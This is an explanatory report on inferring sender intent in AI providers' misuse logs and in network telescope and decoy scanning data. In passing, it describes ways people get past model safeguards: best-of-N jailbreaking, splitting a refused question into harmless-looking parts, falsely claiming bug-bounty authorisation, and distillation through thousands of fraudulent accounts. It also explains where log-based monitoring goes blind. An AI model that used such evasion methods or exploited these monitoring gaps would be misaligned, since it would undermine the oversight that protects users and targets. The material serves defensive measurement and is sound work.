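# Telling benign probing from hostile misuse in AI traffic logs

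## What do an AI provider's logs record, and who sends the traffic?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models, programs that write text and computer code on request, and log what customers send. Their safety staff search the logs for misuse, including break-ins, malware, fraud and attempts to get round the model's rules. People who break into systems and people who test them with permission make much the same requests through the same interface, and the logs seldom contain the reason for a request. The companies therefore have to infer a sender's purpose from indirect evidence, and any estimate of how much of their traffic is hostile depends on that inference.

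In an invented but ordinary log entry, a request arrives at 02:14 on a Tuesday from the account of a small software firm. The sender pastes in forty lines of server code that handle logins and asks the model to find a way past the password check. The log records the account, the key, an address in a data centre, the name of the client program and the length of the exchange, which is 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) in and 640 out. It also records no refusal and a middling score from a classifier, a second program that rates text for danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from somebody who means to patch the code or to break into a system.

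### Who could have sent it

A prompt asking a model to find flaws in login code could come from a criminal who copied the code from a victim's server. It could also come from a tester whom the firm pays to break in before a criminal does, an academic measuring how well the model finds flaws, or a student preparing for a network defence contest. A scanner may also have sent it automatically. Scanners are programs that contact many addresses or endpoints to find out what is there, for any purpose. Some now send prompts, though login code would be an odd thing for one to send. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports a more typical case, in which the title question appeared repeatedly, word for word, in the logs of a honeypot, a decoy service with no real users. Stevens's interpretation is that the senders were looking for open model servers to use, not necessarily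 to exploit.

Authorised testers are people or firms with an operator's permission to attack its system, which may belong to a customer or to the AI company itself. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the model's restrictions for vetted security workers, including penetration-testing firms (which break into clients' systems for a fee), in-house and government red teams, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers. These people use the model against other targets, while other authorised testers attack the model itself. Anthropic has given government red-teamers versions of its models with and without safeguards, plus direct access to classifier scores. It has also run an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules (Anthropic, 2025). In a log, successful work by any of these testers would look like some of the most serious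 misuse.

Hostile senders are just as varied. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulates traffic to an imaginary AI provider, where the hostile senders are criminal organisations, competitors, unskilled attackers, nation-states and insiders. A competitor may only want a large number of answers to train a rival model on. Engineers call this distillation, and each question looks harmless on its own.

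The rest is unknown-intent traffic. It looks like probing or attack, but no evidence establishes the sender's purpose. Operators need this class because without it they would have to count every ambiguous entry as hostile or harmless, and the totals would be wrong by an amount that nobody could check.

### What the log holds and what it leaves out

Providers know a fair amount about the customers who use their consumer products. Under its *US privacy policy*, OpenAI collects a customer's name, date of birth, payment details and rough location, the IP address, browser, device and time of each visit, and the content itself. Separate terms cover businesses that connect their own software to the models through an application programming interface (API). For these businesses, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and the logs may include prompts, responses and classifier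 outputs.

Lee describes in more detail what a safety team could compute from such records. The platform directly records the simplest fields, which are the numbers of requests, tokens and refusals, the gaps between requests, and whether the address belongs to a data centre. Other fields come from further models, such as a safety score or a prompt's perplexity, which measures how unlikely its wording is according to a language model. The last group requires comparing accounts, for example to count how many share a device. Lee knew of no public labelled log and had to invent one, so the list is an informed guess at what providers do, and no provider has confirmed the whole list.

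That work analyzes traffic by session, a run of requests from one account or client that ends with a period of inactivity. Lee considers a single request nearly worthless as evidence and the next twenty more telling, because a prompt that trips a safety filter may be a curious researcher's test, a typing mistake or the start of a jailbreak.

Some logs contain no text. OpenAI lets approved business customers keep their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for prompts and answers on the company's most capable models, with temporary exceptions for eligible customers. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's chat, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. What the logs contain and how long they are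 kept therefore depend on the product, the customer and whether an earlier filter flagged the traffic. A difference in the hostile share of two products' traffic may partly reflect their retention rules.

Missing text is most harmful when a user's purpose shows only across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is routine on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that where the company retains nothing, its existing safety systems judge each interaction individually. They therefore cannot connect the two questions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another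 example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since each designed a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns in the text, which can stay on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's version sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts, so its investigators may see the signal but not the text behind it. The version in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sends the flags to the customer, whose own staff decide what they mean, so Anthropic's investigators may see neither the flags nor the text.

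Longer retention would not supply what the log never had. It has no field for permission: if the software firm signed a contract with a tester last week, the contract is in the firm's files. It has no field for who owns the target, since pasted code carries no owner and anyone can write "my code". And it mostly stops at the answer. Whether the sender then fixed the login page or walked through it is something that happens on machines the provider cannot see. (An AI agent that runs commands on the sender's behalf leaves more of a trail, because the results come back to the model as new input.)

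### Three settings

A hosted service with accounts gives the operator the most information, but an account often belongs to a business with many end users. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such businesses attach a stable, scrambled identifier for each end user. Without one, an abuser and a thousand honest users share a single identity in the log, and OpenAI's only effective sanction may be to block them all.

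A self-hosted model server left open to the Internet has no accounts and requires no key, so its owner sees only an address, a time, a client name and the request. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that used a decoy model server, does not treat such traffic as malicious by default, because the server requires no login and legitimate research scanners such as Shodan and Censys visit constantly. The study also recorded explicit attempts to exploit the server and the model, so the traffic can't be assumed benign either. Operators of network telescopes, which record traffic sent to blocks of unused Internet addresses, have worked with even less information for two decades.

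Traffic can also come from someone who has stolen a customer's valid key, the string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request to prove which account it belongs to. The log then shows a real customer with a paid bill and a clean history, even though someone else sent the requests. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of enterprise customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

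### Content, authorisation and intent

People easily confuse three questions about an entry like the one about the login code. Is the content dangerous, meaning that the response would help someone do damage whoever reads it? Is the sender authorised, meaning that somebody with authority over the target has agreed? Does the sender mean harm? The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as the invented cases in the table show. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

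| Sender and request | Dangerous content? | Authorised? | Means harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hired tester asks for a working exploit against a client's server | Yes | Yes | No |
| A curious student asks for the same exploit to try on a stranger's server | Yes | No | No |
| A hired tester asks for the exploit, runs the agreed test and plans to sell the flaw | Yes | Yes, for the test | Yes |
| An intruder asks which security tools record remote logins | No | No | Yes |
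| A developer at the firm asks how to store passwords safely | No | Yes | No |

Providers' written rules distinguish the content of a request from the sender's intent and authorisation. In mid-2026 Anthropic sorted the activities its cyber safeguards blocked by content, into those that almost always serve malicious ends, such as writing ransomware, and "high risk dual use" activities with legitimate defensive applications. The policy in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids dual-use work if the sender has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. Each is a separate ground, so a curious student who lacks authorisation breaks the policy even without meaning any harm.

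A content filter would block the hired tester in the first row and allow the intruder in the fourth. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes the same two errors in biology, using the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user might be a vaccine researcher, or someone who has split a plainly harmful question into mundane ones because the model would refuse the original.

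Wording that suggests permission is a poor way to tell authorised testers from adversaries, who can type the same words. Lee cites an intruder into Mexican government systems who told Claude, Anthropic's model, that the work was for a bug bounty. Such wording is a reasonable way to sort prompts in a study. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studies how safety training affects security defenders, first selects relevant prompts by eleven attack words that defenders routinely use, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". It then searches for phrases that suggest authorised work, counting "authorized" and the names of student cyber-defence competitions as strong signals and "our system" and "pentest" as weak ones.

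*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) handles this more carefully. It covers 13,765 real questions from Security StackExchange, with separate tags for the goal (benign, dual use, harmful or unspecified) and for authorisation (grounded, claimed, absent or denied). A request that mentions "my server" is tagged "claimed". The tags describe only what is visible in the request, not the person who sent it, and text alone can't support much more than that.

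*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on text filters for AI agents, gives a short proof of that limit. Let O be all the information available to the filter, and let A be 1 if the act is authorised and 0 if it is not. Suppose two situations have the same O but different A. Any fixed rule that uses only O returns the same verdict in both, so it gets one of them wrong. Guessing at random does no better on average. A rule that answers "authorised" with probability p is right with probability p in the authorised situation and 1 − p in the other, so its average accuracy across the two is one half.

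The result holds only when the filter has no information about permission. If it has a trusted policy or the tester's credentials, the two situations no longer look the same. The result also doesn't rule out estimating probabilities. If 99 of every 100 people who send a certain text are harmless, an operator who knows this can assume each sender is harmless and usually be right, but that assumption will never identify the one who isn't.

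### Counting hostile traffic

Adversarial pressure is the amount of hostile effort directed at a system in a given period, measured in a stated unit such as requests, accounts or campaigns. A campaign is coordinated activity by one actor, and a lone attacker counts here as a campaign of one account. The choice of unit can change whether pressure appears to rise or fall. For example, if one actor runs 200 accounts in a week and each sends 50 hostile requests, the total is 10,000 requests from one campaign. If that actor is replaced the next week by 40 unconnected people, each sending 25 hostile requests from one account, pressure falls to 1,000 requests but rises to 40 campaigns.

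| Unit | First week | Second week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 1,000 | down 90% |
| Accounts | 200 | 40 | down 80% |
| Campaigns | 1 | 40 | up 40-fold |

Pressure either fell or rose sharply, depending on the row. The provider's own actions can also change the figures. If it suspends 100 of the accounts in the first week and the actor opens 100 new ones to send the remaining requests, the account count rises to 300, although the numbers of requests and attackers stay the same. In real cases, too, the size of the total depends on whether requests, accounts or actors are counted. Lee cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

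A few measures describe how well a detector finds hostile traffic. For example, a day's log might hold 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hostile, and a detector might flag 30 sessions, 15 of them hostile.

- Prevalence is the true share of sessions that belong to a class, here 2% for hostile ones.
- Recall is the share of hostile sessions that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it leaves alone: 965 of 980, or about 98.5%.
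- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that really are hostile: 15 of 30, or 50%. It drops as hostile sessions get rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

All of these depend on knowing which sessions were hostile. A provider mostly has operational labels, which are day-to-day verdicts such as suspensions. These labels are late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. In Lee's simulation, which sets whether each session is hostile, 3.22% of the test sessions were hostile. Only 1.47% were hostile according to the operational labels. Investigators, who reached verdicts more slowly and confirmed only a fraction of the hostile accounts, labelled 0.70% as hostile.

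## How do network telescopes sort scanners by purpose?

Network telescope operators start with an easier problem than an AI provider does, because a telescope has no customers. No website or mail server answers at its unused addresses, so nobody has an ordinary reason to contact them. Researchers still have to work out who sends the traffic and why, mostly from packets that contain no text.

Much of the traffic is scanning, and some comes from misconfigured machines, such as a printer with a mistyped server address. The rest is backscatter, a side effect of attacks on other computers. An attacker who floods a victim with packets often forges the return addresses, and the victim's computer replies to them. The telescope receives any replies sent to addresses it monitors.

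Researchers can separate scans from backscatter by how a connection starts. Under TCP, the protocol behind most web and login traffic, a computer first sends a packet marked SYN to a port, a numbered entry point for one service. The server replies with SYN/ACK if the port is open and normally with RST if it is closed, which is all a scanner needs to know. Backscatter consists of such replies, so researchers exclude it by keeping only the opening SYN packets. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024) did this for ten years of telescope data in *Have you SYN me?*. They note that a scanner has to send from a real address to get the reply. That address may still belong to a home camera hijacked without its owner's knowledge.

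A single stray SYN packet is weak evidence of scanning, so each group of researchers sets a threshold. CAIDA, the Internet measurement centre that runs a large telescope in San Diego, lists an address as a scanner if it contacts at least 25 unused addresses on the same port within five minutes. Griffioen and colleagues require contact with 100 addresses and an estimated speed of at least 100 packets a second across the whole Internet. A slow scan spread over hundreds of machines could stay below either threshold.

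### The chance of recording a scanner

Suppose a scanner picks each target at random and a telescope covers a fraction f of all addresses. One probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − f, and n probes all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one probe arrives is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Setting this to one half gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f), which is close to 0.693/f when f is small.

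Engineers describe a block by how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed. A /8 fixes eight bits, so it covers 1/256 of IPv4, the older and still dominant address system. A /16 covers 1/65,536. The table also includes two real telescopes. One is ORION, which belongs to Merit Network, an academic Internet provider in Michigan. The other consists of three small /24 blocks that the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in California has used.

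| Telescope | Addresses | Probes for an even chance | Time at 100 probes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full /8 | 16.8 million | about 177 | 2 seconds |
| ORION | 475,000 | about 6,270 | 1 minute |
| A full /16 | 65,536 | about 45,400 | 8 minutes |
| ISI's three /24s | 768 | about 3.9 million | 11 hours |

Griffioen and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide when a scan had ended. Their telescope had 71,536 unused addresses on average, and they calculated that a scanner sending 100 random probes a second would show up within an hour with 99.9% probability. They therefore treated an hour of silence as the end of a scan. (The formula gives 99.9% if the scanner skips the address ranges reserved for special uses, and 99.75% if it does not.)

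The formula fails when scanners choose their targets. *Scanning the Scanners* (Richter and Berger, 2019) found that unused addresses receive the baseline of Internet-wide scanning but little targeted scanning. The formula is also of little use for IPv6, the newer and vastly larger address system, because random probing would almost never find a live machine. Scanners must first find addresses in use, for example by looking up domain names, as *How Did You Find That Address?* (Kappes, Steger and colleagues, 2026) describes.

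### Lists, names and owners

The simplest way to sort scanners is to compare their addresses with published lists. Some organisations scan openly, such as Shodan and Censys, which run search engines for Internet-connected devices. An acknowledged scanner is one whose operator publicly declares who it is, why it scans and from which addresses. Collins, Hussain and Schwab (2023), in *Identifying and differentiating acknowledged scanners in network traffic*, require only a public website and treat published addresses and opt-out lists as optional good citizenship. Collins also maintains a public list of acknowledged scanners, which covered 36 organisations in 2022.

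Lists of benign scanners usually rely on the operator's own statement of purpose. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects attack reports from volunteers' firewalls and decoys, tracked 36 research groups with about 33,000 addresses in May 2025. Ullrich (2025) explains in *Researchers Scanning the Internet* how the center decides that a scan is harmless: "We take people's word for it." The center revises that judgment only if there is evidence of malicious intent. It counts commercial firms as researchers if they look for weaknesses without exploiting them.

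Lists also miss most of the addresses that listed organisations use. Anand, Dainotti and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners*, compared heavy scanners in ORION's 2021 traffic with Collins's list and matched 766 addresses. They then used reverse DNS, which returns the name registered for an address, to search the other scanners' names for 48 keywords taken from the names of listed machines. This brought the total to 4,706 acknowledged addresses, about six times as many as the list alone had matched.

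Griffioen and colleagues combined several lists with reverse DNS and ownership records. They searched the registered network name, the organisation's name, its contact e-mail addresses and the text that a machine returns when somebody connects to it. This probably finds more scanners than any single list, but each keyword match is still an inference. Whoever controls an address normally also sets its reverse DNS name, so an attacker could use a university's name. Checking that the name also resolves to the address catches simple forgeries.

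Scan operators could make this sorting easier by identifying themselves. Ullrich recommends RFC 9511, a published proposal for explaining who is scanning, through either a web address in the probe or a file on the source machine. An earlier study, *Profiling Internet Scanners* (Mazel, Fontugne and Fukuda, 2017), identified 18 documented scanning bodies in 15 years of traffic on a link between Japanese universities and the rest of the Internet. Only seven followed all the guidelines it checked, which ask for a name record, a web page explaining the scan, contact details and a way to opt out. Some well-known bodies, including Shadowserver and a project at Berkeley, did not publish the addresses they scanned from.

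### Tool fingerprints

When neither a list nor a name helps, the packet may show which program made it. Fast scanning tools save memory by keeping no record of the addresses they have contacted. They put a mark in each packet they send so that they can recognise the reply, and anyone else who knows the mark can look for it.

ZMap, a tool that academics released in 2013, originally wrote the number 54321 in a header field called the IP identification. Masscan, a similar tool, fills the same field by a rule:

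IP identification = destination address ⊕ destination port ⊕ sequence number,

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The field has 16 bits, so a random value would fit either pattern by accident about once in 65,536 packets. Mazel and colleagues attributed a scan to a tool only if 95% of its packets matched, which all but rules out accidents. Mirai, malware that has infected hundreds of thousands of household devices since 2016, copies the destination address into the sequence number. Nmap, an older tool, disguises its mark with a secret value, but it reuses the secret, so two packets from the same machine are enough to recognise it.

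A fingerprint identifies the scanning program, but researchers and criminals use the same programs. In Mazel and colleagues' data, documented organizations ran only 22% of the ZMap scans and 32% of the Masscan scans. Anand and colleagues found a similar pattern in June 2022. They removed the acknowledged scanners from ORION's list of heavy scanners and looked up the rest in the database of GreyNoise, a company that runs decoys in many countries to identify scanners. The most common tag was "ZMap Client", on 13,535 addresses, ahead of Mirai on 8,955. Mirai's fingerprint is stronger evidence of harm because the original program scanned to infect more devices, but its source code has been public since 2016 and other programs have adopted its scanning routine.

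The marks are also disappearing. Griffioen and colleagues could trace over 95% of scanning packets to four known tools in 2022, but only 39% in 2024. They attribute the drop largely to scanning organisations no longer using the version of ZMap with the fixed number. ZMap and Masscan are open source, so an attacker can remove the mark as easily as a researcher can. The absence of a mark is now very weak evidence about who sent a packet.

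### Ports, timing and payload

The ports a scanner probes suggest what it is looking for. Collins and colleagues report that acknowledged scanners probe significantly different ports from other scanners, and so presumably look for different weaknesses. Earlier slides by Collins and Schwab (2021), *Categorizing and Analyzing Discrete Dark Traffic Classes*, give examples from ISI's three blocks in November and December 2020. Known scanners more often tried ports 1177 and 54984, which remote-control malware uses on machines it has already infected. Other scanners preferred port 5555 and the Telnet ports, 23 and 2323. Telnet is an old, insecure login service that Mirai exploits. Mazel and colleagues likewise found that documented organizations seldom probed Telnet, even after it came to dominate scanning in general.

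This hint is getting weaker for the largest scanners. According to Griffioen and colleagues, Censys and the security company Palo Alto Networks were scanning all TCP ports by 2024, while universities still tried only a few. A probe of port 23 from Censys is therefore part of a complete sweep. Port numbers can also mislead about which service a scanner is targeting. Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) found in *Cloud Watching* that on some ports at least 15% of scanning traffic was meant for a service other than the assigned one. A telescope that records only the opening packet cannot detect this.

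Timing separates the groups more clearly. Collins and colleagues found that acknowledged scanners work from a limited set of addresses and at predictable times. Collins and Schwab had seen the same pattern, with fixed sources that changed slowly and obviously. In Griffioen and colleagues' data, many addresses belonging to openly scanning institutions ran more than 100 separate scans, and a large group returned every day, while few other addresses ever returned. Lack of a schedule is weaker evidence, since GreyNoise has noticed that some harmless services scan on a schedule and others rarely make contact.

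Mazel and colleagues classed 33% of scanners as "revisitors", which probe the same set of machines again and again. Revisitors repeated their probes at steadier intervals than other scanners, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of interest in a particular target. Documented scanning organisations mostly fell into a different class, "curious", because they probed different addresses in the same network each time. The recordings lasted only one to three days, so a harmless survey would look like a revisitor if it rescanned every machine every few hours, but not if it did so weekly. Before drawing any conclusion about intent, an operator needs to know whether the log shows a scanner returning often to the whole Internet or to one company's login page.

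A packet's payload, the content after its headers, is the most direct evidence of a scanner's purpose and the hardest for a telescope to get. Telescopes normally record the opening packet without replying, and an opening TCP packet almost never carries a payload. To see the payload, researchers need a decoy that completes the connection or a reactive telescope, which answers from otherwise unused addresses.

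Izhikevich and colleagues used decoys and classed a sender as an attacker only if it tried to log in, bypass a login or change the state of the service, for example by running a command. They found that 34% of the traffic to the Telnet port and 24% of the traffic to the port for SSH, Telnet's secure successor, made no attempt to get past the login. On port 80, the web port, 75% of payloads contained no exploit. Earlier studies had assumed that everything sent to Telnet was hostile and everything sent to port 80 was harmless, so they probably misjudged at least a quarter of this traffic. Izhikevich and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter standard misses reconnaissance by somebody who plans to attack later.

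GreyNoise classifies scanners by who runs them as well as by what they send. It labels an address benign if it belongs to a legitimate organisation or individual, GreyNoise has found no malice, and the scanner's web page offers some way to opt out. That label overrides any hostile behaviour, so if a vetted firm tries the user name "admin" with the password "admin" on an SSH server, its address stays benign, while the same attempt from a stranger counts as malicious. GreyNoise audits the vetted firms from time to time and can withdraw the label. The system seems reasonable for reducing false alarms, but a count of "malicious" addresses partly depends on which operators GreyNoise has vetted.

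### How few heavy scanners declare a purpose

In the ORION study, Anand and colleagues applied these methods to a telescope of about 475,000 unused addresses, using data from January 2021 to mid-October 2022. A scanning address counted as "aggressive" if one of its scans reached at least a tenth of the telescope's addresses. In 2022, only 155,010 of the 57 million addresses that contacted ORION met this definition, about 0.3%, yet they sent 65% of the packets. A second definition, based on the number of packets in a scan, identified largely the same addresses in 2021.

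The study then looked for these addresses in live traffic. On the days examined, they accounted for between 1.1% and 5.85% of all packets passing through Merit's three core routers, and for about 0.1% at the University of Colorado. The gap is a poor measure of how heavily each network was scanned, because Merit keeps copies of popular videos inside its network. Much of its users' ordinary traffic therefore never crosses those routers, and the scanners make up a larger share of what remains. Colorado has no such copies on campus. It received more scanning than Merit per block of 256 addresses.

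Very few of the aggressive addresses belonged to anyone who had declared a purpose. In 2022 the study could link 4,418 of them to acknowledged scanners, or 2.9%. Those few were busy, however, and sent 24% of the aggressive scanners' packets. Other studies show the same lopsidedness:

| Study | Period | Scanners counted | Declared, by address | Declared, by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazel and colleagues | 2001–2016 | All TCP scanners on a live link | 0.1% | 0.44% of scans |
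| Anand and colleagues | 2021 | Aggressive only | 3.0% | 20.4% of packets |
| Anand and colleagues | 2022 | Aggressive only | 2.9% | 24.1% of packets |
| Griffioen and colleagues | 2023 | All telescope sources | 0.36% | 51.3% of packets |
| Griffioen and colleagues | 2024 | All telescope sources | 0.62% | 50.9% of packets |

The declared share of packets may have risen from a quarter to a half because of how it was measured, rather than because scanning became more benign. Griffioen and colleagues searched more sources for declared scanners. Their network also blocks Telnet and Samba (file-sharing) traffic before it reaches the telescope. Infected devices send a lot of Telnet traffic, so blocking it probably raises the declared share of what is left.

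The mix of scanners depends on where traffic is measured, even within one company. On 1 October 2022, acknowledged scanners sent about 40% of the aggressive packets at one Merit router, 49% at another and 97% at the third. An analyst with access only to the third might have concluded that nearly all aggressive scanning comes from acknowledged scanners.

Anand and colleagues describe the undeclared scanners as "presumably malicious", but their comparison with GreyNoise supports a weaker claim. GreyNoise labelled a large part of these scanners malicious and hardly any benign, but listed the intention of most as unknown. The lack of a published web page is weak evidence that a scanner is malicious, especially when a list of known scanners misses five addresses in six.

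### Two decades of records at Merit

Long records should help, because some patterns may be clear only over years. Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025), in *Merit Network Telescope*, give a first account of the archive behind ORION, which covers October 2005 to June 2025 and holds more than 390 terabytes. They found that packet rates had grown faster than the volume of data, which suggests more small packets of the kind that scanners send. They have not yet sorted the senders by purpose, and much of the paper is about the obstacles to comparing one year with another.

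The biggest obstacle is that Merit shrank the telescope from a /8 to a /13 in 2018, leaving about half a million addresses. Ismail and colleagues call this a 60% reduction, but a /13 has one thirty-second as many addresses as a /8, a cut of about 97% if both blocks were wholly unused. By the formula above, a random scanner would then need about 6,270 probes for an even chance of appearing in the records, up from 177. Total packets would fall and slow scanners would disappear from the data even if nobody changed their behaviour. Dividing the packet count by the number of addresses corrects for the smaller telescope, except for scanners that concentrated on the addresses Merit gave up.

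The archive is also missing 28,549 of the hourly files it should hold, roughly one in six. Of the missing files, 28% are from 2012, which lacks files for about nine-tenths of its hours. Some losses occurred because traffic surges overwhelmed the recording system, so the missing hours may include some of the busiest.

Ismail and colleagues examined one hour of traffic a week in more detail for 2024. Telnet received about four times the traffic of any other port. Griffioen and colleagues' network blocks Telnet, so it is not among the top ports in their study for that year, where remote desktop logins come first.

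### The unknown majority

GreyNoise's business is identifying scanners, and its decoys collect payloads as well as addresses. Yet Izhikevich and colleagues report that it classed 78% of the scanning addresses it encountered in 2022 as unknown. The label covers every address that belongs to no vetted organisation and has done nothing that GreyNoise tags as harmful. It would include an undeclared student project as well as an attacker who has only scanned so far.

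Most of these addresses probably leave too little evidence for any of the methods to work. Collins and Schwab describe a large population of "short" sources that sent fewer than four packets, appeared on a single day and had not returned up to two months later. An analyst cannot find a schedule in three packets and can rarely determine a scanner's purpose from the port alone.

Counting addresses also overstates how many people are behind the unknown scanners. In Griffioen and colleagues' ten years of data, 55% of scanning addresses belonged to home connections. Internet providers reassign these addresses from time to time, so one infected camera, whose owner has never scanned anything, can appear as several unknown scanners over a few weeks.

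## How do telescopes and decoys distort the picture of attackers?

Researchers can only classify the scanners that reach their sensors, and scanners do not probe the Internet evenly. A telescope and a decoy can therefore record quite different attackers in the same week. Attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave. Researchers have measured many of these errors, so an AI provider can check which would affect its own logs.

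### The same week from different places

Izhikevich and colleagues recorded scans in three kinds of network during the first week of July 2021. GreyNoise supplied decoys in 23 countries, hosted by five cloud companies. Stanford University and Merit each had 64 decoys that recorded the first data each visitor sent. The third kind was Merit's ORION telescope, which had 475,000 unused addresses.

The researchers checked how many of the addresses that contacted a cloud decoy also contacted the telescope on the same port. A scanner that picked targets at random would send the telescope about 1,080 probes for each one it sent to the 440 cloud decoys combined, so nearly every large random scan should have appeared in both. The table gives the actual shares. An attacker here is an address that tried to get past a login or change the service.

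| Port | Visitors to cloud decoys that also reached the telescope | Attackers of cloud decoys that also reached the telescope |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (Telnet) | 91% | 94% |
| 80 (web) | 73% | 84% |
| 443 (encrypted web) | 30% | not reported |
| 22 (SSH) | 13% | 7.5% |
| 2222 (alternative SSH) | 9% | 3.6% |

A telescope alone would have missed more than nine in ten of the addresses that attacked SSH in the cloud. Telnet is the exception, probably because botnets (networks of hijacked devices) probe unused addresses as readily as used ones. Izhikevich and colleagues describe the missing scanners as avoiding the telescope. Some may well be, since the big telescopes' addresses are widely known, but attackers who worked only from lists of cloud addresses would produce the same figures.

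Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, found an even smaller overlap in April 2025. They compared CAIDA's telescope, which has more than ten million addresses, with a new, little-known Dutch telescope with 65,536 addresses and 336 rented cloud machines that never replied. Only 0.6% of the 941,000 scanners they identified appeared in all three.

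The telescopes also differed in where the scanning they recorded came from. China accounted for 35% of the scanners at CAIDA's telescope and the United States for 6%. At the cloud machines, the United States accounted for 73% and China for 5%. A ranking of attacking countries based on one of these sources would have contradicted a ranking based on the other.

However, the 0.6% figure partly reflects the telescopes' sizes. Kempen and colleagues calculated that a scanner sending 100,000 random probes a second would reach CAIDA's telescope about 226,000 times in 15 minutes and the cloud machines seven times. They therefore lowered the cloud's threshold for counting a scanner from 25 addresses to 10, but a scanner at a tenth of that speed would still reach less than one cloud machine per 15 minutes on average and would almost never be counted. The ports that scanners targeted are better evidence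 that attackers have preferences. Telnet ranked first among the scanners unique to either of the conventional telescopes, but twentieth among those unique to the cloud, where encrypted web ports led.

The two studies differ on whether the choice of cloud company matters. Izhikevich and colleagues found that attackers rarely favoured one company over another in the same area and that geography mattered more, especially in Asia and the Pacific. In Amazon's Australian region, for instance, the most common Telnet user names were "mother" and "e8ehome" rather than "root" and "admin". Kempen and colleagues found that two sites of one company in different regions shared more sources (35% of all those recorded at either site) than two companies' sites in the same region (29%). Both findings may be right, because Izhikevich and colleagues compared only the most active networks and most common messages,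 while Kempen and colleagues compared every source address.

### How attackers choose their targets

*Scanning the Scanners* used live servers instead of a telescope. Richter and Berger had access to 89,000 servers of a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites close to their readers. Each server had two addresses in the same small block. People who looked up a website's name received one address, and the company used the other only internally.

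In November 2018, typical addresses in CAIDA's telescope and on these servers each received about 3,000 unsolicited packets a day, mostly from Internet-wide scans. The counts differed among the busiest addresses, with the top 5% receiving at least 4,552 packets a day in the telescope, 5,595 at the servers' internal addresses and 8,187 at their public ones.

*Scanning the Scanners* looked for the scans that caused the excess by comparing how each scan's packets and the servers were distributed across the Internet's largest address blocks. The two distributions should match closely if a scan is random, and more than 99% of simulated random scans had a correlation above 0.7. About 30% of the real scan traffic fell below 0.7, so its senders must not have chosen their targets at random. A third of these localized scans hit ten or fewer of the address ranges that networks announce. The second most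 common port among the localized scans was 8291, which is used by a home router with a critical flaw. That port ranked 273rd in CAIDA's telescope, so an analyst there would hardly have noticed the campaign.

Izhikevich and colleagues tested one way in which attackers might choose, which is to look up targets on Censys or Shodan. They set up decoys at Stanford that imitated web, SSH and Telnet services, in three groups:

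- Eight control addresses had hosted nothing for at least four years, and the researchers blocked both search engines from reaching them.
- Seven addresses had hosted a web page for at least two years, which the search engines had listed. The researchers now blocked the engines here too.
- Eighteen addresses had also been empty for four years. The researchers split them into groups of three and let one search engine find one service in each group.

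They then compared traffic per hour with the control group, leaving out the search engines' own scans. The table gives the ratios.

| Service | Traffic | Newly on Censys | Newly on Shodan | Listed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | All | 7.7 | 15.7 | 17.2 |
| Web | Malicious | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | All | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| SSH | Malicious | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet | All | 72.6 | 1.06 | 201 |
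| Telnet | Malicious | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Each group has so few addresses that not every increase is statistically significant. The study emphasises the 7.3-fold rise in web attacks on addresses with a past listing, the 2.8-fold rise for SSH on Shodan and the 1.6-fold rise for Telnet on Censys. The addresses with a past listing had also carried out Internet-wide scans, so the search engines may not be the only reason they were well known.

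The Telnet row shows that the hostile share of traffic can mislead, because it can fall while attacks increase. A listing on Censys multiplied all Telnet traffic by 72.6 but malicious traffic by only 1.6, which would cut the malicious share to about a forty-fifth of its previous level. A listing can also drive scanners away. Scanners in three networks probed the web decoys that Censys did not list, but not the listed ones.

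Even decoys with the same software, company and region attracted different attackers. Izhikevich and colleagues compared 53 groups of such decoys and found that in 44% of the groups, the leading sources of SSH traffic differed significantly from one decoy to the next. Thousands of machines in a botnet called Tsunami contacted a single address out of 256. Some scanners favor or avoid addresses because of their number. Mirai was about ten times as likely to start on the first address of a /16 block as on any other, and many scanners skip addresses ending in 255, which networks often reserve for messages to every machine.

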